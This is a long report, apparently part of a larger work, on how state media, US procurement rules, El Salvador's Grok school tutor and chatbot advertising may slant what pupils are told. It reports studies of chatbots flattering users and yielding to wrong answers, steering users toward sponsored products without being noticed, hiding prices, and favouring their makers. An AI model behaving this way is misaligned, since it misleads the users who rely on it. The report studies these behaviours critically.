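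OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so researchers tested the companies' models by giving them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests that those phrases were in the training text.

The researchers then gave three copies of Llama 2, a small downloadable model, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text: articles scripted by the government, other news from state-controlled media on similar subjects, and ordinary web pages. All three became more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After much more training on scripted articles, the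 model answered that China is a democracy.

Comparing the three versions helps separate government influence from ordinary differences in text. Some of the shift came from training on Chinese web pages of any kind, although censorship has shaped those pages too. The additional shift from scripted articles is better evidence of state influence, because the comparison articles covered similar subjects over the same period.

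The researchers also looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, and research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that weren't about China. Other GPT and Claude models showed a similar pattern when a model judged the answers, including on questions from real users. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, answers in that language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

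Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* acknowledges that none of these studies proves its claim alone. The comparison of 37 countries shows only a correlation, and nobody knows how closely the Llama 2 experiment resembles commercial training. Together, though, the studies are good evidence that state media affects chatbots made by companies that state does not control. A pupil in Toronto who asks ChatGPT about Xi Jinping in Chinese may get a more flattering account than a classmate who asks in English.

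The Chinese government intended these articles to influence their readers, and it wrote many of them before ChatGPT existed, so none of this shows that Beijing was trying to influence ChatGPT. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on models has so far been unintentional, but they worry that governments now have a reason to influence models deliberately.

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages, may be an attempt to influence chatbots on Russia's behalf. The sites seem to have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later found that only 5% of chatbot answers repeated such claims, mostly on subjects that reliable sites had barely covered. The two tests used different questions,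 and NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already spreading. A pupil who asks a common question about the war in Ukraine would probably encounter such claims at a rate closer to 5%.

### The American order against "woke AI"

The United States has no equivalent of China's content law, but the federal government has set conditions for the AI it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes giving priority to accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

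The administration's main reason is that taxpayers should not pay for tools that put an ideology ahead of accuracy. Its best-known example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. Google's Gemini did this in 2024, and Google suspended its ability to generate images of people. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market.

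Most leading models have leaned left in audits, but the order forbids only deliberate slant. If a model's slant came from its training text, the company could therefore comply without changing the model's answers.

In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to obtain basic documents from sellers, including a description of the model and its rules for acceptable use. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. How strictly agencies apply the principles now depends on individual contracts, so outsiders would need to see the terms and any complaints to judge this.

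Critics object that the order imposes its own viewpoint. It names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion, and calls it destructive. It lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas that belong to that ideology. Researchers study how far systemic racism explains differences in income or health, and politicians dispute it, so an order that treats the idea as a form of bias takes a side. A cautious company might train its model to avoid the subject, and a pupil who asked about it would then get only part of the debate.

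Defenders can fairly say that the order's text gives diversity, equity and inclusion only as an example, that its neutrality principle applies equally to right-wing dogma, and that a government has to judge what it buys by some standard. A better test is whether agencies would reject a model that leaned right. In August 2025 Public Citizen and other advocacy groups argued that Grok's record should disqualify it, but the following month the government's purchasing agency made Grok available across the federal government. This is only weak evidence of a double standard, because the guidance did not exist yet and xAI had already changed Grok's instructions.

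The order does not cover schools or public chatbots, so it could affect pupils only indirectly. Companies might train one model for every customer because separate models cost more, or they might adjust their public chatbots to please a large buyer. Brookings found a noticeable shift only in Grok, whose owner had his own reasons for wanting one. The order is much weaker than China's law, which can keep a chatbot off the market. But both governments have written down which ideas they regard as suspect, and companies that want their approval or money have a reason to take those views into account.

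### Have Western companies changed answers for foreign governments?

Google changed one of its Gemini chatbot's answers after a complaint from India's government. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way, but gave more guarded answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. An Indian technology minister said the answer about Modi broke Indian law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem, and Gemini stopped answering the question.

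Google may have changed the answer because of the minister's complaint, because the three answers were inconsistent, or for both reasons. The following month it restricted questions about India's election, but it introduced similar limits in other countries holding elections. Either way, Indian users got a refusal rather than praise for Modi, so they could at least tell that something was missing.

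In February 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple and the Chinese company Alibaba were preparing software to filter the output of Apple's AI on iPhones in China, as the Chinese government requires. Under that plan, an American company's product would give different political answers in China than in other countries.

OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. This seems to rule out a version that would argue a government's case, but it is less clear whether it rules out one that would omit whatever local law forbids. Pupils would have trouble noticing the omissions because they would see only their own country's version. A researcher could compare two countries' versions by asking the same questions in the same language from each country, which would at least rule out language as the cause of any differences.

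## What happens when a school system adopts one company's chatbot?

When a school system adopts one company's chatbot, pupils have less choice about whose answers they read, and the government that signs the agreement may gain some influence over those answers. The most ambitious example is in El Salvador, where Elon Musk's company xAI and President Nayib Bukele's government announced in December 2025 that Grok would tutor more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. Nine months later Bukele could cite impressive test results from 171 schools, but it is unclear how much Grok contributed to them.

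### What xAI and El Salvador promised

xAI (2025) promised "curriculum-aligned tutoring" that would adjust to each pupil's pace and level. The company and the government would develop the system together and produce methods, datasets and frameworks for classrooms in other countries. Bukele called El Salvador "a testbed for innovation". A longer version of the announcement, reprinted in AI Spectrum India's *El Salvador and xAI launch first nationwide AI-powered education system*, adds that the partners will establish "governance, auditing, and safety frameworks" and describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking".

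Both versions leave out the details that matter most for slant. "Curriculum-aligned" could mean that ministry officials write the tutor's system prompt, approve one written by xAI, or only supply a syllabus. Neither version says whether the datasets will include pupils' conversations or who will own them. Neither names an outside auditor, and if xAI and the government write the auditing rules together, they will set the standard for their own work.

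More information is public about the funding for the wider school reform. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved a $501 million loan for public schools teaching grades 2 to 11, where the youngest pupils are about seven or eight. The bank releases the money as El Salvador makes progress in learning, effective use of technology and strengthening its institutions. Early Warning System's *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*, an entry in a database of development-bank projects, lists the loan agreement among its documents. The bank's press release mentions AI but no supplier, so the loan is not an endorsement of Grok.

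### Which tool did the tested pupils use?

In June 2026 the OECD gave PISA for Schools, a version of its PISA test designed for individual schools, to 1,198 pupils from the 171 schools. Their results in reading, maths and science were comparable with the German and Swedish averages in the main PISA test of 2022.

Musk and Bukele had linked the test results to Grok before they came out. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador" on 30 August, and that Bukele replied that there would be "great news on this in a week". The results followed within the week, but the order of events makes it doubtful that Grok contributed to them.

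| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The school reform starts in ten schools |
| Around mid-2025 | The pilot starts in 171 schools |
| December 2025 | xAI and the government announce their agreement |
| June 2026 | The OECD tests 1,198 pupils in the pilot schools |
| September 2026 | The programme has reached more than 1,000 schools, and Bukele promises it to all public schools within 18 months |

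The first date comes from Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026), which also gives the reform's target as about 500,000 pupils, half the number in xAI's announcement. The second follows from Bukele's statement, reported by Minero (2026) in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, that the pilot had run for just over a year. The pilot therefore began several months before the agreement with xAI. The Salvadoran school year starts around February, so pupils could have used Grok in class for about five months before the test, unless some schools had it before the announcement.

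Products other than Grok were also involved. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* names two more suppliers, the American start-up Kira Learning and the South Korean education company I Hate Flying Bugs. Kira confirms its involvement in a job advertisement, *Implementation Specialist, El Salvador*, which was online in June 2026 and describes plans to grow there from 18 schools to 600. If all 18 were in the pilot, Kira's platform reached about a tenth of the schools tested.

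Pupils in the remaining 150 or so schools may have used Grok, the South Korean company's product, something else or a mixture. It isn't clear which from xAI's announcements, Kira's advertisement or Bukele's reported statements. There is no good basis for crediting the scores to Grok, or for assuming that Grok has shaped what these pupils think. Even in Kira's schools, it is unclear whose model wrote the answers, because Kira doesn't name the model behind the platform in its advertisement.

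### What the scores can show

The results don't describe Salvadoran pupils in general because the pilot didn't test a representative sample. The main PISA test does, and Cormann (2026), in *International launch of PISA 2025*, compares it to an opinion poll because each country tests a sample chosen to represent all its 15-year-olds in school. According to Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026), Bukele explained that the pilot schools joined because they had suitable buildings, internet connections and communities willing to try the new model. He acknowledged that this selection affects how people should interpret the results. He also argued that the government can install connections and train teachers elsewhere. That is fair, but it will be harder to create the same enthusiasm in other communities.

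How the pupils were chosen also matters, since 1,198 pupils in 171 schools is only about seven per school. Bitcoin News, which does not specialize in education, says they were volunteers. If so, the keenest pupils may have signed up and raised the average.

The national results, published on 8 September, were far lower, at 346 in maths, 366 in reading and 385 in science. (El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) swaps the maths and science scores, which doesn't fit the 2022 scores and the gains it reports.) Germany's 2022 averages in the same subjects were 475, 480 and 492, so pupils who matched Germany would be more than 100 points above their own country's averages. Education researchers would normally call a 20-point gain from a school programme large, so much of the gap probably reflects which schools and pupils took part.

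El Salvador's education minister, Karla Trigueros, credited AI and other reforms with the country's gains since 2022 of 12 points in science, three in maths and two in reading. AI can't explain much of that progress, because pupils sat the national test in 2025, when the pilot covered a small fraction of public schools and xAI had not yet announced its agreement.

Teacher attendance also rose during the pilot, from 76% to 97% by Bukele's figures, after the programme required teachers to log in and out of the platform (El Salvador in English, *El Salvador’s AI Education Pilot Coincides With Teacher Attendance Rising*, 2026). Students are likely to learn more when their teacher comes nearly every day instead of three days in four, with or without the software. Bukele counts the better attendance as part of the programme's effect, which is reasonable when deciding whether to fund the whole programme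 but doesn't help anyone judge the AI tutor. He accepted that separating the tutor's effect from that of attendance would take a different kind of experiment. Carranza (2026), in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*, reports that he did not attribute the results to AI tutors alone, since the pilot also paid for better infrastructure and teacher training.

The World Bank praised the results but warned against applying them to the whole school system. Periódico Equilibrium's *Banco Mundial reconoce avances en la educación en El Salvador* (2026) quotes the bank as saying that substantial improvement is possible even in the short term. Because the bank is lending money for the reform and has an interest in its success, its warning is more credible than its praise.

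Even a perfect experiment with these tests would miss the influence that worries critics of chatbots. A pupil could gain 50 points in maths from a tutor that gives a one-sided account of the country's civil war. The reading test comes closest to measuring this influence, because some questions require students to judge how far to trust a source, but it doesn't record what they believe about their government.

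To find that out, researchers would have to survey pupils about politics and history in schools with the tutor and in similar schools without it. They can make this comparison while schools are joining at different times, and economists used a similar staggered introduction to study China's new textbooks. If Bukele keeps to his timetable, no public schools will be left for comparison by early 2028. Pupils would also need to trust that nobody at school could see their answers, or those answers would reflect caution as much as their real opinions.

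### A pupil asks about the state of emergency

El Salvador's recent politics would be difficult for any tutor to explain. Since March 2022 the government has used a state of emergency to arrest more than 80,000 people it accuses of gang links. Murders have fallen sharply, and President Bukele is popular. Human rights groups have documented arbitrary arrests and deaths in custody. If a pupil asks whether the policy worked, a tutor could slant the answer by describing only the fall in murders or only the conditions in prison.

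xAI's promise that the tutor will put truth first may conflict here with its promise that the tutor will keep to the curriculum. A truthful tutor should cover both the murders and the arrests, but keeping to the curriculum means following the account of the ministry, which answers to Bukele. The news report *El Salvador to use Elon Musk’s Grok in public education* describes an educational reform by his government that stresses discipline and courtesy and bans so-called inclusive language. Like many elected governments, this one is entitled to set a curriculum, but parents might never see a system prompt that applied the same policy.

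The tutor's answers could also favour the government without any such instruction. American chatbots have tended to be more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Salvadoran pupils have some protection because about 20 countries use Spanish, and newspapers in many of them write about Bukele. But on a more local subject, such as a ministry's building programme, official statements may make up most of the text a model has learned from.

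Neither version of the announcement describes a test of the tutor on the state of emergency, presidential re-election or the civil war. A simple test would be to ask a school account, the public Grok and another company's chatbot the same 50 questions in Spanish. If only the school version left out the arrests, the likely cause would be the school's instructions or filters. If all three left them out, the training text would be a more likely cause.

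### Common Sense Media's assessment of Grok

The most relevant outside assessment of Grok for children covers its public version. Common Sense Media published it on 27 January 2026, about six weeks after the Salvadoran announcement, and judged Grok to be among the worst AI chatbots and unsafe for children and teenagers (Klein, 2026, *‘Grok’ Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds*, *Education Week*).

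Testers talked to Grok about school, parents, mental health and other subjects, at least once while posing as a teenager. When one complained about an English teacher, Grok replied that the education department trains English teachers to "gaslight you into thinking words are real", and said everything pupils read was propaganda. When another tester wanted to get out of school, it suggested faking illness. The testers also found that Grok was bad at identifying minors, that children could easily reach a "conspiracy mode", and that the "kid" mode did not appear to work.

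The answer about English teachers is so absurd that most teenagers would take it as a joke. Klein doesn't report which mode produced it or how often the testers got similar answers, so it is poor evidence that Grok leans left or right. It is better evidence that the public Grok was unsuitable for schools, since a younger child might take it seriously. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, believes the provocative style was deliberate and called it "a feature, not a bug". X did not respond to *Education Week*'s request for comment.

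Salvadoran pupils may see something quite different from the public Grok, because xAI could write new instructions, add stricter filters and remove the conspiracy mode for a school version. The version it sold to businesses in 2025 was already more politically neutral than the public one. The assessment can't show how the Salvadoran tutor behaves, but it gives a ministry good reason to ask for tests of the school version before children use it. Good results on those tests wouldn't apply to the public Grok, which a pupil might open at home.

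### How other school agreements compare

Other school systems have begun with fewer pupils or narrower tasks. Estonia and Greece each agreed with OpenAI in 2025 to bring ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, into secondary schools. Estonia started with the 10th and 11th grades, when most pupils are 16 or 17, whereas Musk spoke of bringing Grok "to every student in El Salvador".

A project in Peru is a closer comparison because the World Bank is involved there too. The World Bank's *Artificial intelligence in action in Latin America's schools* (2026) describes an AI maths tutor and careers coach that reached about 4,500 final-year pupils in 85 public schools in Lima. The bank's partners on its work in Peru include the education company uDocz, Anthropic and Microsoft. The bank says other governments can adapt the results. A ministry may find it easier to replace one partner when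 there are several. But a careers coach could influence 16-year-olds without mentioning politics, by steering them towards some jobs or universities.

GamesBeat's *eSelf will bring private AI tutors to students worldwide* reports that the start-up eSelf joined Israel's largest school textbook publisher, the Center for Educational Technology, for a pilot that was to begin with 10,000 students. Like xAI, the partners claimed a world first. A textbook publisher has editors who know the curriculum and can check the content, and it has a reason to do so because it could lose its reputation with schools. Harvard University was to help measure the tutor's impact, but it was also to help shape the tutor's educational framework, so it would not have been a fully independent evaluator.

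Amira Learning's *Ministry of Education of Jordan begins transformative national literacy initiative* (2026) announces that Jordan will evaluate how the company's reading tutor affects fluency, comprehension and engagement. These measures suit a reading tutor but, like PISA, they wouldn't detect slant. The risk of slant is lower, though, with a product like Amira, which listens to children read aloud, than with a general chatbot that accepts any question.

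Even AI products with a narrow purpose can cause disputes about parental choice. Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026) reports that New Mexico required pupils from kindergarten to second grade to learn reading skills with Amira, an AI reading tutor, and that parents objected. Parents can keep a six-year-old off a chatbot at home much more easily than they can withdraw the child from a compulsory lesson. New York City, by contrast, restricts pupils' use of generative AI until after eighth grade.

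These agreements differ most clearly in how many pupils they involve at first and how freely those pupils can ask questions. On both measures, xAI's announced plan for El Salvador carries more risk of political influence than a maths tutor in 85 schools. El Salvador has more than a promise of evaluation, because an outside body ran a large test there, but that test covered only school subjects.

### Depending on one supplier

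Using one chatbot in every school has advantages. Officials can check one product more thoroughly than ten, and a school system with a million pupils is well placed to demand a copy of the system prompt, notice of changes and user accounts for outside testers. If testers find a slanted answer, the company can correct it in every school at once.

The company can also introduce a slant in every school at once. xAI rewrote the public Grok's instructions several times in 2025. If a school version shared those instructions, a change meant for adults on X could reach every classroom by the next morning, partway through a history course. A ministry could prevent this by requiring a fixed version for the school year and testing each replacement, but it would then have to wait longer for improvements.

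Buying chatbots from several companies might not give pupils a wider range of views, because most leading models leaned the same way on American political questions. But the chatbots would be unlikely to all change on the same day or at the request of the same owner.

Switching to another chatbot also gets harder as a school system builds its routines around one product. Teachers learn how it works, pupils' progress records build up inside it, and in El Salvador's pilot the platform also logged when teachers came to work. A ministry that wanted to switch would need to export those records in a form another company could use. Price could matter too. Martínez reports that Jen Kha of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm invested in xAI, said El Salvador got Grok for its schools free of charge. If so, the country pays nothing extra while it comes to rely on Grok, but it could face a bill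 later.

El Salvador may be less dependent on xAI than the December 2025 announcement suggested. If Kira reaches 600 schools, it will serve a large share of the programme as it stood in September. Kira also has local content editors, and its staff pass errors on to them. The World Bank's payments depend partly on the use of technology, which gives the government a reason to keep using some digital platform, but not a particular one as far as the press release shows. With two or more products in use, the ministry could ask each one the same history questions and compare the answers before choosing one for the remaining schools.

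## How do commercial aims affect what young users are told?

A company with no interest in pupils' politics can still profit from their questions. It can sell advertising around the answers, keep pupils chatting for longer, favour its own products, or fund the lessons in which teachers and pupils learn about AI. Some of this already happens in ordinary products, but several of the worst fears are still based on laboratory experiments or guesswork.

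| Mechanism | Documented in real products or schools | Shown in experiments | Only feared so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Labelled ads beside answers | Chatbots that push sponsored products when told to | Secretly paid-for answers in a leading chatbot |
| Longer use | A flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025 | Models that give in to a pupil's wrong answer | Flattery designed to keep pupils chatting |
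| Self-interest | Chatbots that link their own makers with good qualities | The same preference when models judge job candidates | Chatbots that argue for their makers' position on AI laws |
| Sponsored teaching | Company money for teacher training | Effects of older classroom advertising on pupils | AI lessons that leave out reasons not to use AI |

### How advertising in chatbots works

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that ads were bringing in income at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, and that this income helps keep a free version available.

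Suppose a student with a free ChatGPT account asks how to choose a laptop for university. The model writes its answer, and a separate system picks an ad to show underneath. That system uses the conversation, the text of each ad and the advertiser's hints about when to show it. If the student has personalisation switched on, it can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory. Advertisers compete in an auction, which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes as second-price and weighted by relevance. In a second-price auction, the winner pays roughly the minimum needed to beat the runner-up, and the weighting lets a well-matched ad win with a lower bid.

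According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers, every ad carries a label, and the model doesn't see an ad unless the user shares it. OpenAI doesn't accept political advertising or place ads near conversations about politics or personal health.

The rules have loosened a little since the launch. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the test was for logged-in adults and that the most relevant ad would come first. OpenAI now considers advertisers' bids as well as relevance, and shows ads to people who haven't logged in. In October it added picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

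OpenAI shows no ads on accounts that it identifies as belonging to under-18s, or on the Edu accounts that schools and universities buy. US Senator Edward Markey, a longtime campaigner for children's privacy, was wary of chatbot advertising in general but called OpenAI's promises "important safeguards" in a January letter. They work only if OpenAI knows which users are children. A 12-year-old who claims to be 20 may see ads chosen for adults if OpenAI's age-estimating software doesn't catch the lie. OpenAI also has no account from which to estimate a child's age if the child hasn't logged in, although the company says the ads it shows to logged-out users are suitable for all audiences.

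Anthropic says Claude will stay free of ads, though its own app is closed to under-18s. Google puts labelled ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that these ads reached ten more countries in October and that American users will also see them after follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes one answer with four sponsored placements. Google has not put ads in the Gemini app, but in December it was recruiting a director to build them. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google plans to use clues from several messages to match users with ads.

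Google's plans also blur the distinction between ads and answers. *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes formats that the company is testing, built with its Gemini models to provide "engaging, helpful answers that connect people with businesses". A label on such an ad still shows who paid for it, but the pupil is reading sales copy that a model wrote in reply to their question.

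### Do the ads stay out of the answers?

Commercial aims seem to affect what users are told in ChatGPT, as far as outsiders can tell. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) describes the first detailed audit of its ads, for which the three worked with a fourth researcher to create 91 simulated accounts. They collected 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations, or roughly three per hundred, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads were clearly separate from the model's text, and most promoted a company rather than a particular product.

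Accounts that simulated people from poorer neighbourhoods got more ads. For each extra $1,000 of household income, the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2%, or about 18% for an extra $10,000. The researchers can't say why, and the pattern doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer people. Students who can't afford a subscription will see more ads in any case, because only the free and cheapest versions show them.

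ChatGPT rarely cites advertisers as sources in answers shown with their ads, according to *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* by SE Ranking, which sells marketing software. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that the advertiser was a cited source in 3.6% of ChatGPT's ad placements and 11.5% of those in Google's AI Mode. Neither figure shows that anyone paid for a citation, because a large laptop maker, for example, is likely both to advertise and to have a useful web page about laptops.

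SE Ranking's results are less reassuring about sensitive topics. ChatGPT showed ads on 29% of the healthcare prompts, compared with 3% in AI Mode. It also showed ads on some prompts about news and politics, and more than half of those ads were unrelated to the question. Some of the healthcare prompts may have been about buying insurance rather than illness, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its own rule. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether software can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions, and these results make that doubt more reasonable.

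The Stern Center also objects that users can't check whether a company has subtly adjusted its model to favour a product. A pupil can't tell from one answer, but researchers could test for this by asking the same shopping questions on accounts with and without ads, and by repeating them after a company starts or stops advertising. If a brand became more prominent in the answers whenever it bought ads, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI was favouring advertisers.

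### Would anyone notice a sponsored recommendation?

The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* ranks possible ad formats from obvious banners to hidden commercial content and puts OpenAI's format at the obvious end. Experiments give some idea of the effects hidden commercial content could have.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest.

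| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22% | 3% |
| First in the chatbot's list, in neutral words | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

Each person's score is the percentage of the books they identified as promoted that really were promoted. People who noticed nothing scored zero. When the chatbot was told to persuade, only 22% of people noticed any steering, though those who did usually identified the right books. Labels didn't reduce persuasion by a statistically significant amount. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, a few more people swapped their book for a dollar, but most who had wanted to keep their book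 still did.

The 61% figure doesn't apply to advertising in ChatGPT today. OpenAI says its model takes no part in promoting ads, so the neutral list is a closer comparison. It did not do significantly better than ordinary search results. People may also resist more when choosing a £900 laptop than a free book. The participants were e-book readers rather than pupils, so the experiment can't show whether children would notice less.

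In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a reason to favour sponsored products, and most models put the company's interests ahead of the user's in many of the tests. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. Qwen 3 Next hid prices in 24% of unfavourable comparisons. The models' behaviour also varied with how rich or poor the user seemed.

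Commercial aims matter most in products built on another company's model, such as a revision app whose maker could use the system prompt to promote its own paid course. No audit has found a school product doing this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models and found that users could sharply reduce sponsored recommendations with a short request for a comparison table. But a pupil has to suspect a sales pitch before thinking to ask for a table.

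### Why do chatbots agree with pupils who are wrong?

A company that sells advertising gains from longer conversations, because each exchange is another chance to show an ad or learn what the user might buy. Roytburg (2025) reported that from 16 December 2025 Meta would use people's chats with its AI assistant to choose the ads and recommendations in their feeds. An expert told Fortune (2025) that this gives Meta more reason to keep people talking. Meta replied that teenagers' accounts have strict limits on sensitive content, which doesn't address how long they chat. A company that charges a flat subscription has a weaker incentive to prolong conversations, since every extra message uses computing power. But it still needs users to like the product enough to renew.

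OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent, but a company can still end up with a flattering chatbot by training it on what users approve of, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that agreement with the user's own views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A model trained on such choices learns sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy.

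ChatGPT's best-known case of sycophancy began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using. ChatGPT started praising absurd business ideas and congratulating users who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

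A few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new version was slightly off, but it did well on the company's standard tests and users in a trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The New York Times later reported that people in the trial had also been more likely to come back to that version each day. There is no good evidence that OpenAI wanted its chatbot to flatter users. The business cause is that the company gave more weight to measures of what users liked than to its testers' doubts, and the same thing could happen at any company that judges its chatbot by popularity.

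In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered roughly two in five goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. This is much better evidence of an effort to prolong use, although the researchers couldn't show whether the makers had written the tactics or the models had learned them in training.

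The most relevant test for schoolwork is how a chatbot responds when a pupil suggests a wrong answer. In *Check My Work?* (2025), Chuck Arvin gave five OpenAI models multiple-choice questions with and without a student's guess. A wrong guess cut accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and a right guess raised it by about as much. The effect was around 30 points for the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, and 8 for GPT-4o. Smaller models cost less to run, so a cheap tutoring product may be more likely to use one.

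OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time in a test, down from 14.5% for its predecessor. In *BrokenMath* (2025), a Swiss and Bulgarian team asked models to prove theorems it had altered to make them false. GPT-5 did best but still accepted the false theorem 29% of the time. The rate depends heavily on how hard the mistake is to spot, and better models have since replaced all of these. A teacher could learn more about a current AI tutor by entering twenty of last term's wrong answers and counting how many it accepts.

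A sycophantic chatbot reinforces what each pupil already believes, whereas one that pushed a doctrine would move all pupils toward the same view. The sycophantic chatbot tells a pupil who blames Germany for the First World War that this is a strong argument, and says much the same to a pupil who blames Russia. Both pupils become more confident without learning why historians disagree. An audit that averaged the two answers might find no slant.

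The remedies can also conflict. To stop a model from giving in, a company has to train it to keep its answer under pressure. That is right when a pupil insists that 7 × 8 is 54. On a question of values, a firmer model may keep expressing whatever slant it already has, so companies need to train for firmness on facts without making the model rigid about opinions. Too little firmness on values is also a problem, because chatbots tend to adapt to a user's politics.

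OpenAI has limited some of what might keep teenagers attached to ChatGPT. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company began moving every user under 18 it can detect to a version that uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. A company that wanted only longer use would have reason not to do this. But *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media said in October that the product had failed in five key areas.

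### Do chatbots favour their own makers?

In 2025, *DarkBench*, by Esben Kran and colleagues, tested 14 models for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One was brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products, for instance when a user asks for a comparison of chatbots. The rate varied considerably between models. However, other models scored the responses, and a company's product may sometimes be the best, so a high score isn't always evidence of unfair favouritism.

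In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Steven Lehr and colleagues asked four widely used models to match words with names. The models overwhelmingly matched good qualities with their own names, companies and chief executives. This preference disappeared when the researchers used the companies' developer interfaces, apparently because the models often didn't recognise which model they were. When the researchers told one model that it was another, it favoured the company it had been told was its own. The preference also affected the models' judgements about job candidates and security software.

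If a model's bias toward its company shifts to a rival when the model is given the rival's name, the company probably did not train that bias in deliberately. It looks more like a general tendency to speak well of whatever identity the model is given. Audits that use developer interfaces would miss this bias, and a pupil who uses a tutor under another brand may not encounter it at all.

Grok offers clearer cases in a deployed product. In February 2025 it had instructions that shielded Elon Musk, and that November it told users he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed the November claim on manipulative prompts. Anthropic, by contrast, writes in Claude's constitution that the company's interests should get no special weight when Claude informs or advises people, though Claude should consider the legal and reputational harm its own actions could cause the company.

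There is little evidence on whether chatbots repeat their makers' views on AI regulation. A test would be fairly easy to design because the companies have disagreed in public. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while Anthropic cautiously supported it after amendments and Musk backed it. A researcher could ask each company's chatbot, without web search, whether the bill should have become law. If each chatbot's answer matched its maker's position, that would be suspicious, though four or five companies are too few to rule out chance.

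Comparing chatbots' answers wouldn't reveal a bias on a question where their makers all have the same interest. For example, a pupil might use chatbots for an essay on whether schools should use AI. Every company that makes a chatbot would gain if schools did. If all the chatbots favoured AI in schools, their answers would look like agreement between independent sources. Anyone checking for this bias would need to compare the answers with something else, such as essays by teachers who hold different views.

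### Company money in teacher training

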